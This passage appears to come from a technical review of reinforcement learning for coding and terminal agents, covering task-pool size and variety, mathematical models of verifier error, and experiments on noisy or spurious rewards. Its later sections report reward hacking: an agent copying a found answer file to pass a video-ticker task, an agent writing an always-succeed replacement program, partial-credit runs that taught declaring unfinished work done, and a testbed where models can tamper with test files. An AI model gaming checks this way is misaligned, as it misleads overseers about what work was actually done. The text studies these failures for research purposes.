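| SWE-Universe | 807,693 | 0.005 |

Because of soft filtering, the system draws more tasks than it learns from. On TMax, each step draws eight useful groups and five to seven all-zero groups, for a total of 13 to 15 per step, or 6,500 to 7,500 over the 500 steps. Even with the smaller number of groups in which every rollout succeeded, the system draws only about half of the pool.

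A run on the "whole pool" is therefore a run on a random sample of it, assuming that the software draws tasks at random. At most 4,000 of the 13,565 tasks can have taught the agent anything. This makes it less surprising that agents did at least as well on under 30% of TMax as on all of it, because the agents trained on all of it had also learned from no more than about 30% of the tasks. The experiment mainly compared a few thousand vetted tasks with a few thousand random ones, so it was unlikely to detect any benefit from the other 10,000.

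The comparison of thirteen pools has the same limitation. SWE-Smith, with 59,000 tasks, did no better than Endless Terminals, with 2,500, but the agent learned from at most 7% of the SWE-Smith tasks. The comparison can show that 2,500 tasks are enough for a run of this length, but not whether 59,000 would be better in a run that used them all.

Very small pools may be an exception. The agent trained on LiteCoder's 602 tasks gained only 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is within the margin of error, and Ivison and colleagues report that training on CLI-Gym collapsed late. Repetition could explain both results. But the agent trained on TermiGen's 3,556 tasks did even worse than the LiteCoder agent, so pools can clearly fail for other reasons too.

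Difficulty also affects how quickly a run uses up its tasks. Late in training on Endless Terminals, when filling a batch took seven times the minimum number of rollouts, the system drew 56 tasks per step, enough to go through the pool in about 45 steps. On TMax, at 13 to 15 tasks per step, one pass would take roughly 900 to 1,000 steps. A developer with an easy pool therefore has more reason to enlarge it, although harder tasks would solve the same problem.

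A developer with a fixed number of rollouts can also choose between more tasks and more attempts at each. Ivison and colleagues tried both in early experiments with 256 rollouts per step. Training was more stable with eight tasks and 32 attempts at each than with 32 tasks and eight attempts at each, which made collapse more likely. These experiments used a different harness and different sandboxes from the final runs, so the result may not carry over.

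The argument for using more tasks is much stronger for a large company than for a university experiment with a budget of one or two days on a cluster. Reflection's four-week run produced over 100 million rollouts on nearly one million tasks, or about 100 attempts per task. With a pool of only 3,500 tasks, the same run would have made nearly 30,000 attempts at each, and the agent would probably not still be learning much from them by the end.

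### Training on two fields instead of eight

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly. They sorted their curated tasks into eight fields by the skills required, set aside about 300 tasks for testing, and trained the 8-billion-parameter agent separately on tasks from two, four, six and all eight fields. The smallest training set contained only about 800 tasks, all in debugging or systems work.

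Before reinforcement learning, the agent solved 32.3% of the test tasks. Training raised this to 53.9% with eight fields, 55.2% with six, 53.6% with four and 49.2% with two. The table gives the solve rates in percent for the two extremes.

| Field of the test tasks | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on eight fields | Trained on debugging and systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 43.5 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
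| Systems | 26.2 | 52.4 | 46.4 |
| Build | 34.4 | 42.6 | 45.9 |
| Data | 29.2 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Graph | 28.1 | 68.8 | 53.1 |
| Numerical | 45.5 | 69.7 | 57.6 |
| Security | 21.9 | 40.6 | 46.9 |
| Text | 44.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| All | 32.3 | 53.9 | 49.2 |

About a quarter of the tasks, from a quarter of the fields, produced nearly four fifths of the improvement. The agent trained on two fields improved by an average of 17 points in the six fields it had not trained on and by 14 points in the two it had trained on. With only about 40 test tasks per field, the results for individual fields are too noisy to rank, but the agent clearly learned something that was not specific to debugging or systems work.

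The drop from 53.9% to 49.2% could be chance. On 300 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the 4.7-point gap is a little over one standard error of the difference. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than that because the agents took the same test. If the drop is real, it could have causes other than the loss of variety. The small set also had fewer tasks, so the agent met each one more often, and it may have trained for less time. The settings that Yao and colleagues list for their 8B runs limit training to ten passes over the training set and to 400 steps. With 800 tasks and 32 per step, ten passes take 250 steps, while the larger sets would have reached the 400-step limit. Yao and colleagues do not say whether they kept these settings for the experiment.

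A more important limitation is that the test tasks came from the same pool as the training tasks. One model wrote them all, in one format and with the same kinds of verifier, so an agent could do well on the test by learning what such tasks usually look like, without getting better at terminal work in general. It could even learn to exploit weak verifiers, since the test tasks passed the same imperfect filter and probably share many of the defects it missed. Scores for the two-field agent on Terminal-Bench would have been more informative.

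Yao and colleagues hypothesize that this result occurs because reinforcement learning shapes general habits rather than adding skills. They examined six habits and found that training on two fields also changed them in the other fields. They also had GPT-5.4 check the agent's work on 589 benchmark tasks for 60 skills, such as installing a package, before and after reinforcement learning. Skills that had often occurred together still did so afterwards (a correlation of 0.83), but the agent now used them on different tasks. How similar tasks were in the skills the agent used on them had a correlation of only 0.27 with the same measure before training. Some of that change is probably noise, because even an unchanged agent would not solve a task the same way twice.

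If the hypothesis is right, variety matters most before reinforcement learning begins. A further experiment by Yao and colleagues supports this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on two sets of about 13,600 demonstrations each. One covered a wide range of skills, and the other consisted mostly of file handling, with almost no demonstrations of running Python code or installing software. The two models scored about the same after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning on the same curated tasks, the model trained on the broader set scored much higher. Since the sets were the same size, the difference must come from their content. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to collect varied demonstrations and use a smaller, cleaner pool of tasks for reinforcement learning, at least with a weak model that needs the demonstrations.

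### One kind of problem or four

The fields in TMax differ in subject, but the agent does much the same work in all of them, typing commands until the files or services are in the right state. Tasks can also vary in the kind of work they require. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang et al., 2026) studied this kind of variety with programming problems that a model answers in a single reply, without tools or a sandbox.

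One study trained Qwen3-8B-Base on either 25,000 or 81,000 real problems from programming contests. Both runs levelled off early, and the larger set brought no proportional gain. The researchers then added 20,000 generated problems to the 25,000 real ones and kept the amount of training the same, so the model saw each problem less often. This mixture of 45,000 did better than the 81,000 real problems on most measures of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. Adding problems from a new source therefore helped more than adding a larger number of the same sort.

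The code used to generate problems also affected the results. A model wrote each problem around either a solution to one of the real contest problems or a random excerpt of 25 to 50 lines from a large public collection of code. Sancaktar and colleagues matched the two sets for difficulty. When added to the real problems, the set based on random code gave better results than the set based on solutions, which they attribute to greater variety. When they trained on generated problems alone, the two sets gave about equal results.

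The main test of variety used 20,000 generated problems in each run. In one run, every problem asked the model to write a program from a description and some examples of its input and output. The other run had 5,000 problems of that kind and 5,000 each of three more:

- given a program and its output, find an input that produces it
- given a program and an input, predict the output
- given a program and a test, find a valid input on which the test fails

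The model trained on four kinds of task did clearly better in mathematics, which neither run had included, than the model trained only on writing programs. On LiveCodeBench, it solved slightly fewer problems on the first try but more when it had ten tries. It also avoided a problem of the program-writing run, in which the model got better at easy problems but worse at medium ones. The same pattern appeared when it was compared with a model trained on 25,000 real contest problems. A second model, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, also did better in mathematics and with ten tries after training on the four kinds of task than after training on the real problems.

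This is stronger evidence for variety than the eight-field experiment is against it, because both runs used the same number of problems and the benchmarks came from elsewhere. The two findings are compatible if new subjects add little and new kinds of work add a lot. Predicting a program's output takes careful step-by-step calculation, which may be why it helped in mathematics. An additional field in TMax might only exercise skills that the other fields already cover.

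A computer can check answers to the three added kinds of problem almost perfectly by running the given program, so adding them made the pool more varied without making its rewards less reliable. But adding unfiltered terminal tasks usually increases both variety and false rewards, and this study doesn't show which would have the greater effect.

### Small pools that worked well

Ivison and colleagues found that training Qwen3.5-9B on 3,100 tasks it had made itself raised its scores by 12.6 points on Terminal-Bench Lite and 6.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These gains were about three quarters as large as those from the repaired TMax pool, which had more than four times as many tasks.

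The size of the pool probably explains little of the missing quarter. Both runs trained on 4,000 groups, so the agent attempted each task in the small pool only slightly more than once on average. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote and repaired the larger pool, may have produced better tasks. There may also be no real difference, since the 3.6-point gap on Terminal-Bench Lite is only about 1.3 standard errors.

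Ivison and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from problems it set itself because building a task is often easier than solving it. They give the example of a sudoku, which anyone can make by filling in a valid grid and deleting numbers. The maker then knows the answer without having to work it out. They leave open whether weaker or stronger models could also learn from their own problems. The result means that tasks need not be scarce. A small team can generate thousands with an open model, so it can discard many of them.

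Corecraft is a very different kind of small task pool. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, built a simulated customer-support organisation and had experts write the tasks and grading criteria. After one pass of reinforcement learning, the open model GLM 4.6 went from solving about 25% of held-out tasks to about 37%. It also improved by roughly four to seven points on three outside benchmarks of tool use, so skills learned in one carefully made environment can evidently transfer to others. But Surge AI did not train a second model on a cheaper or carelessly built version of the same environment, so the experiment can't show that the care was necessary. The company also has an obvious commercial interest in concluding that expert-built environments are worth paying for.

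After training on the terminal tasks in TMax, a large and varied collection, the 9-billion-parameter agent of Ivison and colleagues improved on other kinds of task. Its score rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified and from 72.2% to 93.3% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The AIME gain came partly from learning to use the terminal for geometry. But training on Corecraft, which is small and narrow, also improved results on other kinds of task, so transfer alone is weak evidence that a pool needs to be varied.

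### Choosing which tasks to use

Researchers studied how many tasks an agent needs long before language models could write them. Procgen, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a set of 16 simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones, and it could take as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. A method from 2021, prioritised level replay, returned more often to levels where the agent's prediction of its own score had been least accurate. Agents trained this way did better on new levels than agents trained on randomly chosen ones. Both findings concern networks that started with no knowledge of the world, so the figure of 10,000 is a poor guide for language models. The games are also scored correctly, whereas in a pool with faulty verifiers an unexpected reward may be a sign that the agent has found a shortcut, and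 a method that favours tasks with unexpected rewards would keep returning to those tasks.

Sancaktar and colleagues found that the choice of tasks also matters for language models. They measured difficulty by how often another model solved a problem in 32 attempts, and trained separate models on 3,036 easy, medium or hard problems. Easy problems, solved 81% to 91% of the time, gave quick early gains, but the model seemed to specialise in them. The model trained on hard problems, solved 5% to 16% of the time, rarely earned a reward and learned slowly. Medium problems gave the best balance of speed and general improvement. When the training set mixed all three, the easy problems dominated what the model learned.

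They also tried to help the model solve hard problems by first giving it easier versions of them. This made it better at the hard training problems, but had only a marginal effect on benchmarks compared with unrelated problems of the same difficulty. Training on medium problems and then easier ones gave more balanced results than the usual order from easy to hard, although it was not clearly better than using medium problems throughout.

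These findings partly support and partly weaken the case for scale. A developer needs a large supply of tasks from which to pick those of the right difficulty, but a few thousand of these can be enough for a run of moderate length. Adding the remaining tasks may do harm, even if they all have perfect verifiers.

However, selecting problems by success rate can go wrong when their tests are weak, as an example from Sancaktar and colleagues shows. One generated problem was meant to test whether a model could work out if a set of jobs with deadlines and dependencies could be finished in time. Because of a formatting error, the description was missing and the model saw only examples, yet it passed the tests in all eight attempts. One of its programs only checked whether the total duration of the jobs was below the limit, which happened to give the right answer in every test. The model that wrote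 the problems was then told that the perfect success rate meant this one was too easy, and was instructed to write a new version of a different difficulty, although the real fault was that the tests were too weak. If the success rate had been 50%, the problem would have looked like ideal training material despite the same fault.

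## How much verifier error training tolerates

False rewards can spoil training or only slow it down, depending mostly on whether the agent can influence when the verifier errs.

### A model of random errors

Suppose an agent truly completes a task in a share $p$ of its rollouts. The verifier rewards a failed rollout with probability $a$, the false-positive rate, and refuses to reward a successful one with probability $b$, the false-negative rate. The share of rollouts that earn a reward is then

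$$q = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

A successful rollout earns $1-b$ on average and a failed one earns $a$, so their rewards differ by $1-a-b$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in a large group of zeros and ones is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The average advantage of a successful rollout therefore exceeds that of a failed one by

$$\frac{1-a-b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and a perfect verifier, this gap is $1/\sqrt{0.21}$, or about 2.18. If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, then $q = 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.31$, and the gap falls to $0.7/\sqrt{0.31 \times 0.69}$, or about 1.51. Training still reinforces real success, but about 31% less strongly.

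Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same gap and use it to predict how fast an agent learns. They reduce the problem to one task on which every attempt is either good or bad. In terms of the success rate $p$, their equation is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{1-a-b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Only the factor $1-a-b$ can be negative, so it sets the direction. If $a + b$ is below 1, the success rate climbs towards 100%, however slowly. At exactly 1 the rewards carry no information, and above 1 the agent gets worse. Verifiers written by language models mostly seem to be on the right side of this line: the main score that Yin and colleagues use equals $1-a-b$ in percent, and it ranged from 10.6 to 62.1 across 19 models.

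The two kinds of error do different amounts of damage, and the difference depends on how hard the task is. The table shows this difference at three success rates.

| True success rate | Perfect verifier | 10% false positives | 10% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.14 | 2.79 | 6.77 |
| 30% | 2.18 | 1.86 | 2.03 |
| 98% | 7.14 | 6.77 | 2.79 |

If the agent succeeds once in fifty attempts, a verifier with a 10% false-positive rate gives about 83% of all rewards to failed attempts. A 10% false-negative rate only withholds the reward from a tenth of the rare successes. On tasks the agent has nearly mastered, false negatives do more harm than false positives. Rad and colleagues find that the failure rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the training time if there are no false negatives, but only in inverse proportion to the training time if there are. Halving the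 remaining failure rate therefore takes 2 times as much total training with false negatives and 1.4 times as much without them.

The share of defective tasks in an audit is not an error rate in this sense. A judge may call a verifier too weak even when its $a$ is only 0.05. This partly explains how an agent can learn from a pool in which nearly every task has a fault.

### Errors the agent can bring about

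In the model, the verifier's errors are independent of the agent's behavior. Random test failures caused by a slow server nearly fit this assumption, but a test that accepts any file in the right format violates it, because the agent can trigger the error at any time by producing such a file.

Suppose honest attempts pass 31% of the time, as in the example, and a shortcut that never does the task passes 90% of the time. If 1% of rollouts take the shortcut, the overall pass rate is 31.6%. The shortcut then gets an average advantage of +1.26 and honest attempts get −0.01, so training makes the shortcut more common. In this model, that happens however rare the shortcut is at first, as long as the agent tries it at all.

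False negatives can make false positives more dangerous. With the false-negative rate at 20%, even flawless work passes only 80% of the time, less often than the shortcut, so getting better at the task would not keep the agent from learning the shortcut. If the rate were 5%, flawless work would pass 95% of the time, and the outcome would depend on whether the agent learned to do the task before it came to rely on the shortcut.

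Error rates measured before training would give almost no warning, because they depend on which attempts the agent makes. While 1% of rollouts take the shortcut, the verifier accepts about 11% of failed attempts instead of 10%. Once nearly all failed attempts are shortcuts, the same verifier accepts about 90% of them, and $a + b$ is 1.1.

### Experiments with random errors

To test such predictions, researchers deliberately corrupt the rewards from a verifier they trust. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and varied the two error rates between runs. As predicted, scores on new problems rose when $a + b$ was below 1 and fell when it was above 1. But noisy rewards also led to lower final scores, not just slower training, at least within the length of these runs. With $a + b$ at 0.7, the model finished at 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were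 false negatives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report these scores in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors.

Gupta and Joshi also describe one of the most favourable results, from Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards for 40% of their training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when trained with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for only 30% of questions, although the formula predicts at worst slow learning at that rate.

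Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether the pattern of errors matters as well as the rate. They trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and evaluated them on 90 others with correct tests. Every row of the table except the first has a 10% error rate. The scores are each model's best, where 1 means passing every test.

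| What the corruption reverses | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results of a whole group of rollouts | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results of single rollouts | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Reversing the verifier's verdicts for a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. At a 10% rate, there are nine correct updates for each reversed one, so on average 80% of the signal remains. Reversing verdicts on single rollouts changes how attempts rank within a group. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the same error rate produces an average of 0.7 false successes alongside 0.9 real ones. Most of these rows come from only one or two runs, so the small differences mean little.

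The title of Plesner and colleagues' paper overstates its results. With rewards reversed for whole groups, Qwen3-8B stayed within one point of its score with error-free rewards up to an error rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval at 20% extends to a loss of 2.9 points. At 40% the score dropped substantially. The experiment also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed rewards in one pass usually had correct rewards in the next, whereas a badly written verifier makes the same mistake every time.

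Persistent errors have done more harm in some experiments. Zhu and Kang (2026), whose paper calls noisy data destructive, replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers from a model. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered scores on five mathematics benchmarks by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4% of their supposedly wrong answers were correct, so an experiment can contain less noise than its designers intended.

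In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the verifier's errors depend on how the model formatted its answer. The false-positive rate was always 20%, while the false-negative rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others, such as decimals. The sum of the two rates, $a + b$, never exceeded 0.65, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score still fell from 20.3 before training to 17.6 afterwards. Keeping $a + b$ below 1 therefore does not guarantee improvement when errors depend on the agent's output.

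The damage from verifier errors also depends on the training method. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), who trained for a fixed time, penalised the model for moving away from its original version, and left out the clipping rule. In a short test, restoring that rule recovered about six points. The penalty can also prevent longer training from repairing the damage, because a weaker reward signal balances the penalty at a lower success rate.

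### Experiments with exploitable errors

The clearest experiment on errors that an agent can learn to trigger is in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). Two models were trained to add and subtract decimal numbers, so the researchers could compute the right answer and track every false reward. With a perfect verifier, the models' success rate rose from about 20% to about 90%. Making the verifier misjudge a random 20% or 50% of either the correct or the incorrect answers mostly just delayed this improvement.

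Gupta and Joshi then made the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its success rate stopped improving at about 64%. When the word was "python", the model began to write Python-like code and make up the program's output, and they report that its success rate fell to 0.6%.

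Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would receive from a perfect verifier. If this average is positive, the trigger tends to occur in good work, and rewarding it does limited harm, but learning stops once every output contains the trigger because all rewards are then equal. If the average is negative and the trigger is common, training reinforces bad work and the model collapses.

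They tested this with triggers, which were three-word or three-token sequences that initially appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs. The rarer triggers that went with wrong answers became rarer still and did no harm, even though the verifier always rewarded them. This contradicts the simple prediction that a shortcut with a higher reward spreads however rare it is. That prediction treats each behaviour as a separate option, but in a neural network, learning to solve the task properly can also suppress the habits that produce the trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that a trigger that worked only half the time did not spread either.

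Another test shows that the error rate alone predicts little about how well training works. When Egashira and colleagues let the verifier accept answers slightly above or below the correct one, training stalled below the level reached with an accurate verifier. When they allowed errors on only one side, which halved the range of wrong answers rewarded, the models did even worse, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

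Even extreme false negatives were much less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, almost nothing earned a reward at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic. OLMo, the other model, learned to fool the language detector by repeating English words. Systematic false negatives can still train odd habits into a model, and a verifier that rejects every answer in some field prevents any learning in that field.

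Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step largely rescued the runs that had stalled, but the collapsing runs needed it on every second step. Even where scores recovered, in most cases the model kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Errors in real verifiers

Results are mixed for verifiers whose errors were not introduced on purpose. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on the original, rather weak tests for short Python problems with training on stronger ones. The weak tests gave false rewards to 8.8% of rollouts, and close to half of those programs were genuinely wrong. These errors did not spread during training in any of three model families. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2.

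Each weak test probably had its own loophole, with no single trick that worked on many problems. The worst 18 of the 250 training tasks accounted for about half of the false rewards, so a developer who can find those tasks could remove about half of the false rewards by repairing only them.

*HardTests* (He and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same question for programming. Yao and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues as evidence that stronger test cases can improve a model's coding, whereas the leaky tests had only a tiny effect. The two findings need not conflict, because a weak test matters more when the model rarely succeeds, as the first table shows, and when the wrong programs that pass share a feature that a model can learn.

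False negatives do moderate harm to training. According to Gupta and Joshi, *TinyV* (Xu et al., 2025) found that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected were correct. Models trained with a small second verifier that caught such cases scored 54.5, compared with 51.8 for models trained without it.

Using a language model as the verifier is riskier. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct work, so the smaller judge's false positives are a more likely cause of the poor result than its false negatives, although each judge was used in only one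 run.

Cai and colleagues found a case in which training with a language-model judge made the model worse. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 12.6 on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 15.9 after training with a rule-based checker and 8.7 after training with the judge. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81% accurate also made a model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These accuracy figures are too specific to one set-up to serve as a general threshold.

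### Correcting for known errors

If the error rates are known, the algorithm can compensate for them. The first of two methods by Cai and colleagues replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{1-a-b}$$

For $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. On average, correct work then earns 1 and wrong work earns 0. Cai and colleagues had to apply this correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. The method also becomes unstable as $a + b$ approaches 1, because it divides by $1 - a - b$.

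The second method needs only the false-negative rate, $b$. It multiplies the update for a rewarded rollout by $b$ and the update for an unrewarded one by $b - 1$, here 0.2 and −0.8. On average, correct rollouts then have no effect and wrong ones become less likely. Cai and colleagues estimate $b$ during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers.

In the experiment with format-dependent errors, the two corrections raised the final average from 17.6 to 31.2 and 31.9, about as good as ordinary training with the rule-based checker. With the checker's natural errors, the second method scored between 1.4 and 2.4 points higher than uncorrected training on four models. Gupta and Joshi report that it failed on the wrong reference answers used by Zhu and Kang, even when given the true error rates.

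Neither method protects against a shortcut that usually passes the verifier. In the earlier example, a shortcut that passes 90% of the time would earn an average corrected reward of $(0.9 - 0.1)/0.7$, or 1.14, more than the 1.00 for correct work. This happens because the correction uses one average error rate for all wrong work, and the shortcut passes far more often than wrong work does on average.

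### Improvement from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from training on random rewards, which according to the model should teach nothing because they carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi review the evidence on this result. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little with the same training or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to the clipping rule, which they argued can amplify habits the model already has, in this case writing its reasoning as code. Wu and colleagues (2026) suspected that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest in 54.6%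 of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the second explanation and proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that memorisation is the full explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the effect of clipping is too small to carry a learning signal, that stronger models benefit more, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

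The apparent dependence on model family may instead reflect what a model can already do, but not yet reliably. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained a mathematics instruction followed by random text. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random text without the instruction gave a sharply different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction also told the model how to format its final answer, so part of the gain may come from learning that format.

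These results weaken any argument that if agents improve on a task pool, its verifiers must be good. A terminal agent could also improve by getting used to the harness, or by relying more consistently on habits it already had. Training an agent on an uncleaned pool with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on the pool's verifiers.

### From short answers to long tasks

Most of this evidence concerns models that give a single answer. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi count that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model and most used mathematics. They found no training studies of how verifier errors affect agents on long tasks. Ivison and colleagues' comparison of TMax before and after repair comes close, but it cannot be used to test the formula because the verifiers' true error rates are unknown.

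The basic arithmetic should carry over to multi-turn tasks, since GRPO uses only the final rewards and ignores how many steps led to them. Compensating for errors takes more compute, though. In the first example, the gap shrank by 31%, so distinguishing it equally well from chance takes about twice as many rollouts. Doubling the number of rollouts may be practical for short answers, but it often isn't for 30-turn terminal sessions.

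Verifier errors in agent tasks also tend to be concentrated in particular tasks, since most of the false rejections that Yin and colleagues found came from verifiers that reject everything. If 20% of the verifiers in a pool reject everything and the rest are perfect, the average false-negative rate is the same as if every verifier rejected 20% of correct work. But only the second pool gives correct rollouts misleading negative advantages. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a checker's errors are correlated within a group of rollouts even in mathematics, although shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

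False positives are the bigger worry because a terminal agent has many more ways to influence its reward. A model solving an arithmetic problem can only vary its text, while an agent can search for stored answers, edit files and try different outputs. The agent's tasks may also share a weakness. The flaws in the short Python tests seem to have had little in common, but many TMax tests inspect only the finished output, so an agent that learns to write plausible output without doing the work could earn rewards on many tasks.

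Egashira and colleagues' experiments also suggest that mixing clean tasks into a faulty pool has limits. If clean tasks work like the perfect verifier in those experiments, they could keep an agent competent without removing its shortcuts. The agent might then work honestly except where faulty tests let it cheat, and a benchmark with sound tests would detect only part of the problem.

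## How weak verifiers teach shortcuts

A model can learn to trigger an error that a researcher has planted in its verifier. Agents may learn similar habits from accidental faults in a generated task pool, but this is harder to establish because studies of terminal agents rarely report what the agents did on the faulty tasks or how their behaviour changed during training. Most of what we know about that change comes from testbeds that researchers deliberately made exploitable.

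### Rollouts on faulty TMax tasks

Yao and colleagues describe ten rollouts on defective TMax tasks, including the backup task and the Rust task. Five rollouts received a false-positive reward and five a false-negative one.

In another, the agent had to reconstruct the text of a news ticker from a video by extracting one frame per second, reading the bottom of each frame with character-recognition software and repairing the garbled letters. While exploring the sandbox, it found a file containing the correct text. It still attempted the task, but when it compared its reconstruction with the file, the similarity was only 0.368, and the tests required 0.85. The agent then replaced its own text with the text from the file and received full reward.

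Another task supplied a program meant to check whether a software version meets a condition, such as being at least 1.0.0, and required a replacement written in Bash. The supplied program was broken and reported success every time the agent tried it, even for version 0.9.0. The agent noted the apparent bug and wrote a replacement that always reports success. The tests only checked whether the two programs agreed, so this also earned full reward. This is less clearly cheating than the ticker case, because the task required a program that behaves like the supplied one. But the instruction also required version comparisons, Boolean operators and parentheses, and the agent implemented none of them.

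One of the false negatives is the formula task whose tests store a slightly wrong answer. It probably teaches an agent nothing, since every correct calculation fails and hardly any wrong one would match the stored value. Another false negative looks more harmful. The agent had to find the latest video frame before a given time by binary search, which works only on sorted data. The reference program skipped the sorting and gave wrong answers. The agent sorted the frames, answered correctly and got no reward. A rollout that also skipped the sorting would probably have passed, so a group containing both rollouts would have taught the agent to be careless.

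The ten rollouts show that defects in the pool can corrupt the reward in both directions. Yao and colleagues chose them to illustrate types of failure, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, and their even split between false positives and false negatives may not match the pool. A single rollout also can't show that an agent has learned a shortcut. That would require comparing the share of rollouts that use the shortcut early in training with the share that use it late in training.

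In three of the five false positives (the ticker, the backup program and the scanner for binary files), the agent took the shortcut only after an honest attempt had failed. Other honest attempts at the same task would probably fail too, and a shortcut gets its largest advantage when they do.

### Higher rewards, lower benchmark scores

Yao and colleagues also report a training run that went wrong. Early in their project they trained on TermiGen, in which their judge later found few clean tasks. They started from a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned on the narrow set of about 13,600 demonstrations, which mostly show file handling. The reward gave partial credit:

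$$r = 0.5 \times \text{share of tests passed} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}$$

The bonus was 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise.

During training, the agent's rewards and its scores on tasks of the same kind rose, but its scores on the outside benchmarks fell. This is one of the few cases in which reinforcement learning on an unfiltered pool left an agent worse than it started. The agent's outputs also became shorter. After reading rollouts, Yao and colleagues concluded that it had mainly learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task finished.

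Partial credit makes this easy to learn. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight passes three of four tests and gets a reward of 0.375, while the other seven pass one each and get 0.125. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the better rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a complete solution gets among seven complete failures. Training then reinforces unfinished work as strongly as finished work, as long as no other rollout in the group does better.

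Yao and colleagues repeated the training from a model fine-tuned on their broad set of 78,000 demonstrations and kept everything else the same. The benchmark scores improved, both with partial credit and with a reward for complete solutions only. The faulty verifiers were still there, so they were not enough to make the agent worse, even with partial credit, and the starting model mattered too. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model with the skills to do the tasks needs shortcuts less, which fits the rollouts in which the agent cheated after failing. But the broad set was also almost six times as large, so the benefit may come from more practice as well as from variety.

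It is much less clear that weak verifiers contributed to the original decline. No run used a cleaned version of TermiGen. Partial credit rewards incomplete work even when every test is sound, so it could have trained the agent to stop early by itself. An agent that specialised too much in TermiGen's kind of task would also improve there and get worse elsewhere. When Ivison and colleagues trained the stronger Qwen3.5-9B on TermiGen, it improved slightly on Terminal-Bench Lite and hardly at all on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the pool seems to be of little use to a capable model but not harmful.

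### Cheating learned from demonstrations

To count shortcuts reliably, researchers need tasks on which they can compute both the reward and whether the agent earned it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides such tasks, using a number game in which the model must combine all the given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The problem and the test are in separate files, and the model can edit both, so it can pass the test by solving the puzzle or by tampering with either file. The reward depends only on whether the test passes. Simple arithmetic on the original numbers shows whether the model really solved the puzzle.

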